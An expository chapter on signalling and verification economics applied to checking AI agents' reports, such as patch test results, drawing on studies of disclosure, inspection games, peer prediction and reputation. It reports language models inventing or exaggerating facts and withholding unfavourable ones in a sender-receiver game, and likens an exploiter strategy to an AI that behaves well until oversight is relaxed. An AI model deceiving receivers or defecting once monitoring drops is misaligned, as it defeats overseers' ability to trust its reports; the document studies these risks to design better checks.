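A signal that is reliable because it is hard to produce loses its value if senders find an easier way to produce it. Lachmann and colleagues expect natural selection to favour such shortcuts. Penalties that receivers impose are more durable, because senders can't reduce them.

Language models have made written job applications easier to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short tasks by submitting a written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job description, and measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying.

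Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers spent about a minute and a half on an application, and the same worker's applications scored higher when the worker spent longer on them. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of winning the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where the median winning bid was $100. Effort also predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. A good proposal therefore worked as a signal, much as education does in Spence's model, although it took only minutes to write.

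In applications submitted after March 2024, the same difference in scores was worth less than $10. Scores had risen, while the time spent on proposals had fallen. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower, and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to the earlier data, then simulated the market without written signals to estimate how losing them affects hiring. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers were hired less often partly because they tended to charge more, and partly because visible characteristics such as ratings explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers as a group were hardly worse off, because lower wages made up for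 the lower ability of the workers they hired.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined how employers behaved when the platform introduced its writing tool in April 2023. Workers on certain paid plans could generate a tailored letter with one click, and employers couldn't see who had done so. The tool helped workers most if their earlier letters had been generic. After its launch, the association between a tailored letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for letters written without it, so workers who tailored their own letters also lost part of the benefit. Employers gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact, which favours established workers over newcomers.

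Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages over the five months after the launch. Their callback figures compare the market before and after the launch, and GPT-4 had come out only a month before the tool, so the tool may not be the whole cause. *Labor market signals* (2026) also reports that language models improve weak applicants' letters most. Those applicants didn't get more interviews as a result, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

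The single-crossing condition explains why employers couldn't just ask for longer cover letters. AI reduced the effort of writing most for the workers who had found tailoring hardest. If it had halved the effort for everyone, letters twice as long would have separated able workers from the rest as well as before. Once writing takes everyone the same effort, however, making letters longer doesn't help employers tell workers apart.

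Pages of detailed test results in a patch report were once some evidence that somebody had run the tests, because inventing them took work. A language model can now write them in seconds without running anything. The receiver also learns less from a trial task when the applicants are AI agents, because an operator can use an expensive model for the trial and a cheaper one for the job.

Writing tools weaken a deposit less, since they don't change what the sender forfeits. But they can lower the chance of detection by making false reports more convincing. If that chance fell from 0.25 to 0.1, the deposit would have to rise from 20 to 50 to keep the expected penalty the same.

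## Messages that can be checked

A deposit deters lying only if somebody finds out whether the report was true. The receiver can sometimes find out before it acts, by checking evidence the sender attaches, such as the log of a test run, or by rerunning the tests itself. Economists call a message verifiable if the receiver can check the evidence behind it. Even when messages are verifiable, the sender can leave information out and the receiver has to decide what to check.

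### Why silence can mean the worst

Suppose the receiver can install the patch on any share of its servers, and the right share is 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, each equally likely. The sender wants the widest possible rollout, whatever the right share is. If it could only talk, nothing it said would be credible. But it has a test log that proves the right share, which it can show or withhold but can't forge.

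If no sender ever showed its log, the receiver would respond to silence with the average, 62.5%. A sender whose log proves 75% or 100% would then do better to show it, so the receiver should take silence to mean 25% or 50% and respond with 37.5%. A sender whose log proves 50% would then do better to show it too. That leaves only the sender with the worst log, so the receiver responds to silence with 25%, and that sender gains nothing by hiding its log.

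Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. It holds even if the two sides have no interests in common. It also applies to true but vague statements. If the sender proves only that the patch suits at least half the servers, the receiver should respond with exactly 50%, because a sender with a better log would have proved more.

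Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, gives general conditions under which full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome: the sender can prove any true statement and always prefers a higher action, and the receiver gets diminishing returns from raising its action. The argument has other weaknesses outside the model.

### When silence is ambiguous

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose one sender in five has no log because its test run crashed. If the senders with the worst logs also stay silent, they make up another fifth of all senders. Half of the silent senders then have no log and average 62.5%, and the other half have the worst log, at 25%, so the receiver responds to silence with about 44%. A sender with the worst log gets 44% instead of 25% by hiding it, so the unravelling stops there. If half of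 all senders had no log, the response to silence would be about 54%, and senders with a 50% log would hide theirs as well.

Senders whose runs really crashed lose out, since they would get 62.5% if the receiver believed them. A receiver can reduce the ambiguity by having its own platform save the logs automatically, so that logs rarely go missing by accident.

Disclosure may also harm the sender, for example by revealing customer data in the log. If that harm is as bad for the sender as losing 15 percentage points of the rollout, a sender with a 50% log would end up with the equivalent of 35% by showing it. That is less than the 37.5% it gets by staying silent along with the worst type, so the process can stop a step early. But if the receiver had assumed the worst from the start, silence would bring only 25% and the same sender would show its log.

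Even when evidence is free and every sender has it, the receiver has to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. Withholding bad news was therefore a reasonable response to lenient receivers. In the patch example, a receiver that responds to silence with 40% rewards every sender that hides the worst log.

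### How often to check

So far, the evidence has been free to read and impossible to fake. Suppose instead that the sender only reports "passed" or "failed", and the receiver can rerun the tests before deciding whether to install the patch. Rerunning them lowers the receiver's payoff by 2. The sender gains 5 from a lie that goes unchecked but loses 20 if a check exposes the lie, perhaps through a forfeited deposit or a complaint. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

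If the receiver checked every "passed" message, the sender would never lie and the checks would be wasted. If it never checked, the sender would always lie and checking would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, both therefore act at random, each with the probability that makes the other indifferent between its options.

Let c be the probability that the receiver checks a "passed" message. A sender with a bad patch is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when

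5(1 − c) = 20c, so c = 0.2.

Let f be the share of "passed" messages that are false. A check costs 2 and saves the receiver 40 if the message is false, so the receiver is indifferent when

40f = 2, so f = 0.05.

The sender reports "passed" for all the good patches, which are 60% of the total. If it also does so for a share x of the bad ones, then

0.4x / (0.6 + 0.4x) = 0.05, so x is about 0.08.

The receiver checks one "passed" message in five, and the sender lies about 8% of bad patches. An unchecked message is true 95% of the time, well above the 80% threshold, so the receiver can install patches it hasn't checked.

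| Change to the example | "Passed" messages checked | "Passed" messages that are false | Bad patches reported as "passed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Penalty rises from 20 to 45 | 10% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Sender's gain rises from 5 to 10 | 33% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Cost of a check falls from 2 to 1 | 20% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Loss from a bad patch rises from 40 to 90 | 20% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

A larger penalty halves the checking but has no effect on lying, because the sender's payoffs determine how often the receiver has to check, while the receiver's payoffs determine how many lies it tolerates. If fewer than 5% of messages were false, a check would cost more than it saved, so the receiver would stop checking and the sender would gain by lying again. In the earlier calculation for deposits, the chance of detection was fixed, so a large enough deposit stopped all deliberate lying. Here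 the receiver responds to a larger penalty by checking less, so it needs cheaper checks to reduce lying.

The receiver would do better if it could commit to a rate of checking. In the equilibrium, it gains about 4.7 per patch on average. If it always checked slightly more than 20% of messages, the sender would stop lying and the receiver would gain almost 5.8. But the checks would then lower its gain without ever finding a lie, so it would be tempted to stop checking. An audit that runs automatically, at a rate the receiver can't easily lower, removes this temptation. A larger penalty is then useful, because the receiver can commit to fewer checks.

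Checks can also miss false reports. If a check catches only half of them, the receiver has to check 40% of "passed" messages, and 10% of all such messages are false. If it catches only a quarter, 20% are false, and installing an unchecked patch gains nothing on average.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

The receiver in the inspection game checks at the same rate however long it has dealt with the sender. But people often stop checking someone who has proved reliable, and some theorists define trust as this reduction in monitoring. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds this definition into a strategy for repeated games. The definition lets an observer measure trust by counting checks, without knowing what an agent thinks or confusing trust with cooperation.

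In each round of a repeated game, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect, and checking what the other one did lowers an agent's payoff. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action, so it has to check every round. A trusting strategy begins the same way. Once it has seen the partner cooperate often enough (three more times than it defected, in the main analysis), it keeps cooperating and checks each round with a probability of only 25%. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

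Trust can greatly reduce the payoff lost to monitoring. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, each act of monitoring lowers an agent's payoff by 0.25, and the game lasts 50 rounds. A tit-for-tat agent loses 0.25 per round to monitoring, while two trusting agents each lose about 0.07.

Perret and colleagues also included a strategy designed to exploit this trust, which cooperates until the partner stops monitoring closely and then always defects. These two strategies competed with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in a population of 100 agents that tended to copy whoever was doing better. The researchers calculated how much of the time the population would spend on each strategy in three kinds of game:

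- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Adding the two trust-based strategies increased cooperation at every monitoring cost they studied. The trusting strategy was the most common one at intermediate costs. When monitoring was expensive, unconditional defection became the most common.
- **Stag hunt.** The trusting strategy was common but did little for cooperation. Reciprocity helps cooperation get started in this game, but unconditional cooperators then do best because they never pay for monitoring.
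- **Snowdrift.** Here an agent would rather cooperate alone than have nobody cooperate, but does best if the other agent does the cooperating. The effect was again small.

Trust was more useful when agents made mistakes. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. A trusting agent doesn't notice most accidents, so cooperation continues. Error rates of up to 10% didn't reduce the benefit of trust in any of the games, and with some errors the trust-based strategies increased cooperation even in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit was greatest when agents made mistakes 2–3% of the time.

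Reducing the spot checks from 25% to 4% of rounds increased cooperation in the stag hunt and snowdrift games but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff formulas may explain the drop. In a 50-round game, an exploiter profits from its defection for about four rounds on average when its partner checks 25% of the time, and for about 21 rounds at 4%. Perret and colleagues compare this exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developer relaxes oversight.

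The model is an imperfect guide to patch reports. The researchers fixed the trust threshold and the rate of spot checks instead of letting them evolve, and an agent that loses trust can never regain it. The stakes are also lower in the model, where an agent that cooperates with a defector never loses more than it would have gained from mutual cooperation, whereas a receiver loses four times as much from a bad patch as it gains from a good one. The case for continued spot checks is therefore stronger for patches, but the 25% rate has no special significance.

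### Reports that are only partly checkable

Many reports mix claims the receiver can check with claims it can't. A developer's agent might attach a test log and add that the code is easy to maintain. An example from Wu shows how the evidence can make the uncheckable claims more credible.

A firm can hire an applicant for finance, hire them for accounting, or reject them. Half of applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from any other hire. Whatever their skills, applicants get 2 from a finance job, 1 from an accounting job and 0 from rejection. If applicants can only talk, the firm rejects everyone. Skilled applicants have a degree, but it doesn't show which skill they have. If the firm knew only that an applicant had a degree, it would lose 0.5 on average by hiring them for either job.

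Combining the degree with a request for a department can work. In one equilibrium, analysts and accountants both show the degree. Analysts ask for finance, while accountants ask for finance half the time and accounting the other half. A graduate who asks for accounting is certainly an accountant, and the firm hires them. One who asks for finance is an analyst with probability 2/3, which makes the firm indifferent, and it hires half of them. Both requests are then worth 1 to a worker, so nobody gains by changing. The degree excludes unskilled applicants. Without it, they would make the same requests, and the requests would no longer be credible.

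*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how language models handle such mixtures. In its game, MixTalk, the sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, a medical insurance claim or a used car. The receiver has tools that can check half of the facts, but it can use them only two to eight times, depending on the version, and each use reduces its payoff. It then estimates all the facts, including any that the sender left out. The sender's payoff falls with each claim it makes and rises if the receiver overestimates certain facts. The sender is also penalized if a reliable check contradicts one of its claims. Five models, which newer versions have since replaced, played both roles against one another. The table shows the results for the game with 24 facts. The ratings estimate each model's strength relative to the others.

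| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Receiver's accuracy | Receiver's spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 1.68 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.63 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse", but the evidence for a general trade-off is weak because they tested so few models. Among the four reasoning models, rankings in the two roles have a correlation of −0.8. Including GPT-4.1-mini, which came last in both roles, brings the correlation to 0.1.

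The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation of the receivers' ratings. All five models were about equally accurate, and a receiver's score was roughly its accuracy minus its spending. The better receivers skipped checks they didn't need. GPT-4.1-mini spent two to four times as much as the others without being more accurate. As a sender, it was the only model that never misstated a fact.

Kimi did well as a sender in the 12-fact game by inventing and exaggerating facts, but receivers caught it more often in the 24-fact game. Gemini omitted more than any other model there, which made receivers warier of it. Still, receivers generally weren't very suspicious of silence. In the larger game, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated missing facts at almost exactly their prior average. Some leniency is justified because each claim lowers the sender's payoff, so silence is ambiguous. But receivers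 in Jin and colleagues' simpler game made a similar mistake.

One pair of models, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, then played under changed rules. When Grok could make claims freely and GPT-5-mini couldn't check anything, Grok lied far more. When GPT-5-mini automatically saw the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5-mini was most accurate when it saw the truth automatically and least accurate when it couldn't check anything.

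Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. For each case, they found the receiver that had done best against the same sender. They summarised how often these winners had checked each kind of claim and how much they had spent, and added the summary to Grok's prompt with a spending cap 25% above the winners' average. Grok's average score rose by 6.5% in the 24-fact game and by 0.8% in the 12-fact game. In the 24-fact game, its spending on checks fell by 18.7%, and its accuracy didn't fall.

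These gains may not last in practice, because the researchers tested the new prompt on messages the senders had already written, so the senders could not notice that Grok was checking less. In the inspection game, a sender that noticed would lie more.

### What cryptography can prove

Sometimes the receiver can't check a claim because the evidence is confidential. For instance, a supplier may not want to show a customer its accounts. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier prove a statement about its accounts without revealing them. The customer also needs to know that the accounts are genuine. The supplier can show this with an attestation, a digital signature that ties data to its source.

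The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on both for AI agents. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes a centre that the University of Cambridge and its partners are setting up with a £2.4 million grant from the agency. The centre's web page, *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, describes a hypothetical negotiation between a manufacturer's agent and an unfamiliar supplier's agent. The centre hypothesises that agents able to exchange cryptographic proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without such proofs, would not. It plans to test this with prototypes built on language models and to develop game-theoretic models of when further evidence is worth obtaining.

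Kleppmann explains the method with the example of low-carbon steel. A sample of the steel may show how a company made it, but not how much carbon was emitted in producing the hydrogen and electricity the company used. The company could instead prove that a list of bank transactions is genuine, link each payment to a digital invoice, and attach emissions data to the invoices. A zero-knowledge proof could then establish that the company bought no coke, the fuel for blast furnaces, and bought plenty of green hydrogen and renewable electricity.

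Kleppmann acknowledges that cryptography itself can only prove relationships between numbers. The buyer must trust the bank's certificate and any sensors or certification bodies that supply data. In this example, the buyer does not need an auditor to look through the supplier's records, but it still relies on several institutions, even though CCTI describes its aim as verification "without trusted intermediaries".

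The proof can also be incomplete. The company must show that it isn't reselling another producer's steel, but a proof about one bank account doesn't rule out purchases made from another account. As with any selective evidence, a buyer has to ask what the company may have left out.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), which sets out the thinking behind the funding programme, describes programmable cryptography as not yet practical for many applications. Secure hardware can already do similar jobs, but with weaker guarantees. The document also lists open research questions, such as how an agent can verify that a sensor reading is authentic or that a manufacturing process took place as claimed. According to *Funded projects*, ARIA is supporting work on watermarks in robots' movements and on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer.

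A claim about a patch is easier to check than one about steel because a patch is digital. The sender could run the tests on secure hardware that signs a record of the code, the tests and the result. If the receiver trusts the hardware, it knows that the patch passed those tests and no longer has to estimate the probability h that the sender is truthful. But the signed record doesn't change the error rate e, so the receiver still has to judge how good the tests are. The sender might also have left out a harder set of tests that the patch failed, so it is safer for the receiver to choose the tests.

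If such proofs become easy to produce, they will also affect senders that don't use them. A supplier that refuses to show its records now may be protecting trade secrets. If it could prove its claims without revealing those secrets, buyers would have more reason to suspect that a refusal means the claims are false. That would put pressure on dishonest suppliers, but it would also hurt honest ones that can't yet produce the proofs.

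## When agreement between senders is evidence

If a receiver can't check a report, it can ask another sender. When a sender reports "passed" for every good patch and half of the bad ones, its report raises the probability that the patch is good only to 0.75, short of the threshold of 0.8. If another sender with the same error rate tests the patch independently and also reports "passed", the odds double from 3 to 6 and the probability rises to 0.86, so the receiver should install the patch.

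A sender that merely copies the earlier report adds nothing. It would say "passed" whether the patch was good or bad, so the probability stays at 0.75. Often the receiver can't be sure whether the second sender copied. If it did so with probability c, and otherwise ran its own tests, its report has a likelihood ratio of

1 / (c + (1 − c)/2) = 2 / (1 + c).

The receiver needs a likelihood ratio of at least 4/3 to raise its odds from 3 to 4, so the second report is enough only if c is at most 0.5.

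### Shared blind spots

Senders can make the same mistake without copying each other, for example because they run the same tests. Suppose a quarter of bad patches have a fault that no sender's tests detect, and each sender independently passes one in three of the other bad patches. Each sender still passes half of all bad patches, so a single report is as strong evidence as before. The table shows the probability that the patch is good when every sender reports "passed".

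| Number of reports | Independent senders | Shared blind spot | Copies of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

With the shared blind spot, no number of reports is stronger evidence than two independent ones. The last column also applies when one party sends all the reports under different names.

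The receiver can estimate how independent two senders are from how often both passed patches that turned out to be bad. That rate would be 25% for independent senders, 33% for senders with the shared blind spot, and 50% for a sender and its copier. The overall rate of agreement is less informative because, in this example, all senders agree on every good patch.

### Two biased senders

Senders may also agree because they both want to mislead the receiver. In the one-sender model, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can credibly say only whether the state is low or high. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, added a second sender that also knows the state and reports after the first, and proved that the receiver still can't always learn the exact state. The second sender helps if the two have opposed biases, but if both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better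 than consulting one.

Simultaneous reports can work better, at least in theory. Suppose both senders want an action 0.12 higher than the receiver does, and the receiver acts on the lower of the two reports. If one sender reports the true state of 0.50, the other can't raise the action by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it, so it is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth.

Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out two weaknesses in this equilibrium. The senders can agree beforehand to report 0.62, and then neither has a reason to break the agreement. Truth-telling also stops being an equilibrium if each sender has even a tiny chance of being mistaken. Exaggerating makes no difference when the other report is correct, but raises the action when the other report is too high by mistake.

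When the senders are biased in opposite directions, the receiver can deter lies by reacting to disagreement in a way that both senders dislike. Battaglini shows that this can get both to report the whole truth if their biases add up to no more than half the range of possible states. But in one such equilibrium, if the sender that wants a higher action reports 0.51 and the other reports 0.50, the receiver acts as though the state were 0. It is hard to see why a receiver would draw that conclusion, and a tiny chance of error again rules out truthful reporting.

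### Questions with more than one dimension

Battaglini's main result is that a receiver can do much better when it has two decisions to make. Suppose it must choose how widely to install the patch and how much spare server capacity to rent. One sender earns money from installations, so it wants a wider rollout, but it has no stake in the capacity. The other sells capacity and has no stake in the rollout. The receiver should believe the first sender only about capacity and the second only about the rollout. Each sender then controls the decision where it agrees with the receiver, so it has no reason to lie.

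This also works when each sender is biased on both decisions. Treat the two decisions as coordinates on a map, and a sender's bias as an arrow from the receiver's preferred point to the sender's. The receiver uses the report only to choose a position along a line at right angles to the arrow. If the sender's report moves the action a distance t along that line from the receiver's preferred point, then by Pythagoras's theorem

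sender's loss = (length of the arrow)² + t².

The loss is smallest when t is 0, however long the arrow is. The published version of the paper (2002) therefore concludes that full revelation is generally possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. It fails when the two arrows lie along the same line, because both reports then cover the same coordinate and the receiver learns nothing about the other coordinate. The receiver must also know the direction of each sender's bias.

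Unlike the one-dimensional equilibria, this equilibrium survives small errors, because the two reports cover different issues and can't contradict each other. It also withstands some collusion. Suppose each sender has a bias of 0.12 on its own issue, and they agree that each will exaggerate by 0.06 on the other's behalf. If both keep the agreement, each sender's loss falls from 0.0144 to 0.0072. But a sender that tells the truth while the other keeps the agreement loses only 0.0036, so each has an incentive to break it, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

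The result depends on the possible states being unlimited. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a government dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other favours the military. Under Battaglini's approach, the government asks each adviser how much to spend on the other's favourite. If an adviser lies, the two recommendations could add up to more than the budget, and the government needs a response that doesn't reward either adviser for lying. No such response exists if the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions. The rollout and capacity decisions avoid this problem if the receiver can choose any combination of the two, but not if both come out of one tight budget.

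### Paying for reports that predict other reports

So far, the senders have cared about the receiver's decision. A sender with no stake in it may have little reason to work carefully, and if the truth never comes out, the receiver can't pay for accuracy directly. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) propose comparing each sender's report with another sender's, a method they call peer prediction.

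In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A reviewer forms a high opinion of a good product with probability 0.85 and of a poor one with probability 0.45. Even a reviewer with a low opinion should believe there is a 0.54 probability that the next reviewer has a high one. Paying reviewers simply for agreeing would therefore encourage this reviewer to say "high".

Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast. A report of "high" implies a 0.71 probability that another reviewer will say "high", and a report of "low" implies that this probability is 0.54. The reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other reviewer's report.

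| Reviewer's report | Other says "high" | Other says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Low" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with a low opinion has an expected score of −0.69 for saying "low" and −0.75 for saying "high". Honesty is also best for a reviewer with a high opinion, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. Adding a constant to every score makes the payments positive without changing these incentives.

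The advantage of honesty is small, though. If a reviewer received an outside payment of 5 for a false "high", such as a bribe from the seller, the scores would have to be about 80 times as large to outweigh that payment. The best and worst scores would then differ by more than 70.

A more serious problem is that reviewers can also score higher by ignoring the product altogether. If every reviewer always says "high", each scores −0.34, whereas honest reviewers average about −0.63. A reviewer who switched to "low" would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that this kind of equilibrium gives strictly higher payoffs than truthful reporting in the original method.

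Later methods solve this by comparing reports on several products. In a simple version by Dasgupta and Ghosh, reviewers gain points when their reports on the same product match and lose points when their reports on different products match. In the example above, honest reviewers agree 62.5% of the time on the same product and 54.5% of the time on different ones, for a net score of 0.08. Reviewers who always say "high" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to more than two possible ratings and proves that no equilibrium in their model gives reviewers a higher score than honest reporting.

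That proof covers reviewers who each base their reports on their own opinion. If two reviewers instead said "high" whenever a product's name had an even number of letters, they would always agree about the same product and about half the time about different ones. They would score 0.5, far more than honest reviewers, because peer prediction rewards whatever the reviewers have in common, whether or not it is the truth.

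Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. A small model, the "expert", predicts one model's answer to a question before and after seeing another model's answer. The second model's score is

log P(first model's answer, given the second's) − log P(first model's answer).

Training on these peer prediction scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning, although the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Models that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

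Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs. They also show that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if many models have starting beliefs drawn independently from one population. Language models may not satisfy either condition, since they learn from much of the same text. If two models share a misconception, each one's wrong answer helps predict the other's, so both answers score well.

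### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

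Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In such cases the answer key can be incorrect. But flawed questions are unlikely to explain a rate of 60%.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the figure falls to 96%. It falls further, to 92%, if each model also fails half of the questions that the other fails.

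So whether models fail on the same questions matters more than whether they then choose the same wrong answer. When the only possible reports are "passed" and "failed", only the shared failures matter, because two senders that are both wrong about a patch must have given the same report. A receiver therefore can't use Kim and colleagues' figures to work out how much evidence a second "passed" adds. It needs to know how often both senders pass the same bad patches.

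Shared errors also limit what voting can achieve. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions, and the vote was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting didn't reveal which one. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because finding that model requires an answer key.

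Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. A receiver that asks a model to review a patch report should therefore prefer one from a different company, although that doesn't guarantee independence.

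### Corrupted reports in a group

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested what groups of language models do when some of their public reports are unreliable. Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models and played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. In the main version, hunting stag yielded a payoff of 4 if at least three of the five agents did it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yielded 2. The agents announced their choices in turn, and each could see the earlier announcements.

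In each group, the software reversed the choices of one or more "corrupted" agents and had the model write a new justification to match. The other agents didn't know how many were corrupted or which ones. The reversed choice appeared in the public record and counted as the agent's action in the hunt.

With one corrupted agent in five, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time. The success rate fell sharply once more than two in five were corrupted, and was 12% with four in five. Most of this drop came directly from the software reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses three of them, only two hunters remain, so the hunt fails whatever the agents believe. If hunts were scored on the agents' original choices, 78% would still have succeeded with four corrupted agents. Random actions did less damage than reversed ones only in the first two rounds. Mixing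 different models in a group made no significant difference, though there were few comparisons.

The honest agents responded to the reports. An agent that had seen only "stag" reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen none. A simple rule that chooses stag when the share of "stag" reports is high enough to make stag the better choice matched 83% of honest agents' choices. Changing the rule to give more weight to speakers whose earlier reports had matched the outcome raised this only to 85%, so there is little sign that the agents learned whom to trust.

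However, it isn't clear that the honest agents should have distrusted the reports. A corrupted report misstated the agent's choice but correctly stated the action that would count. Liu and colleagues leave for later work the case where a report is false and the agent still acts as it originally chose. In this experiment, the honest agents may have paid too little attention to the reports. With four corrupted agents, the honest agents earned an average of 1.44 per round but could have earned 2 by always hunting hare. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told them to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium.

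## Reputation as a belief about what kind of sender this is

A receiver that has dealt with a sender before can compare the sender's earlier reports with what happened afterwards. If the reports were accurate, it can raise h, its probability that the sender is truthful. The sender's reputation is then what receivers believe about its type. But a strategic sender knows that receivers keep track, so it may report accurately for a while in order to be believed later. Reputation can also keep an agent honest when there is no doubt about its type, because future partners would punish a lie.

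### A few committed types

Repeating the trust game doesn't by itself create trust. Suppose both players know that the trustee is selfish and that they will play ten rounds. The trustee will abuse trust in round ten, so the trustor won't trust it then. Nothing the trustee does in round nine can change that, so it will abuse trust in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Reinhard Selten found the same problem, known as the chain-store paradox, in a game about a monopolist that wants to deter competitors.

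Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure of the monopolist's preferences. In their game, the monopolist faces a series of rivals, one at a time. A rival gets 0 if it stays out of the market, b (between 0 and 1) if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights. An ordinary monopolist loses 1 by fighting and gets 0 by giving way, so it wouldn't fight if it faced only one rival. However, the rivals think there is a small probability that this monopolist is what game theorists call a committed type, which prefers fighting and will always do it.

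An ordinary monopolist now has a reason to fight early rivals, because giving way would reveal its type and all later rivals would then enter. In equilibrium, a rival stays out if its probability that the monopolist is committed exceeds bⁿ, where n is the number of rivals left, including itself. If b is 0.5 and the probability is 0.1, rivals stay out until only three remain, because 0.5⁴ is less than 0.1 but 0.5³ is greater. With 100 rivals, 97 therefore stay out, even though each is 90% sure that fighting would cost the monopolist money. If the probability were only 0.001, 91 would still stay out. Milgrom and Roberts explored many of the same issues in a companion article, using models with more institutional detail.

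Doubt can also make a selfish trustee behave well. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which a board fills a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 per term to the board. A second candidate is worth 1 in a term when they behave well and 0 in a term when they misbehave, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that this candidate prefers to behave well. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it chooses the second candidate for at least the first four, because even a candidate who prefers to misbehave will behave well for three terms and with probability one half in the fourth. The board gets about 4.2 on average over five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate.

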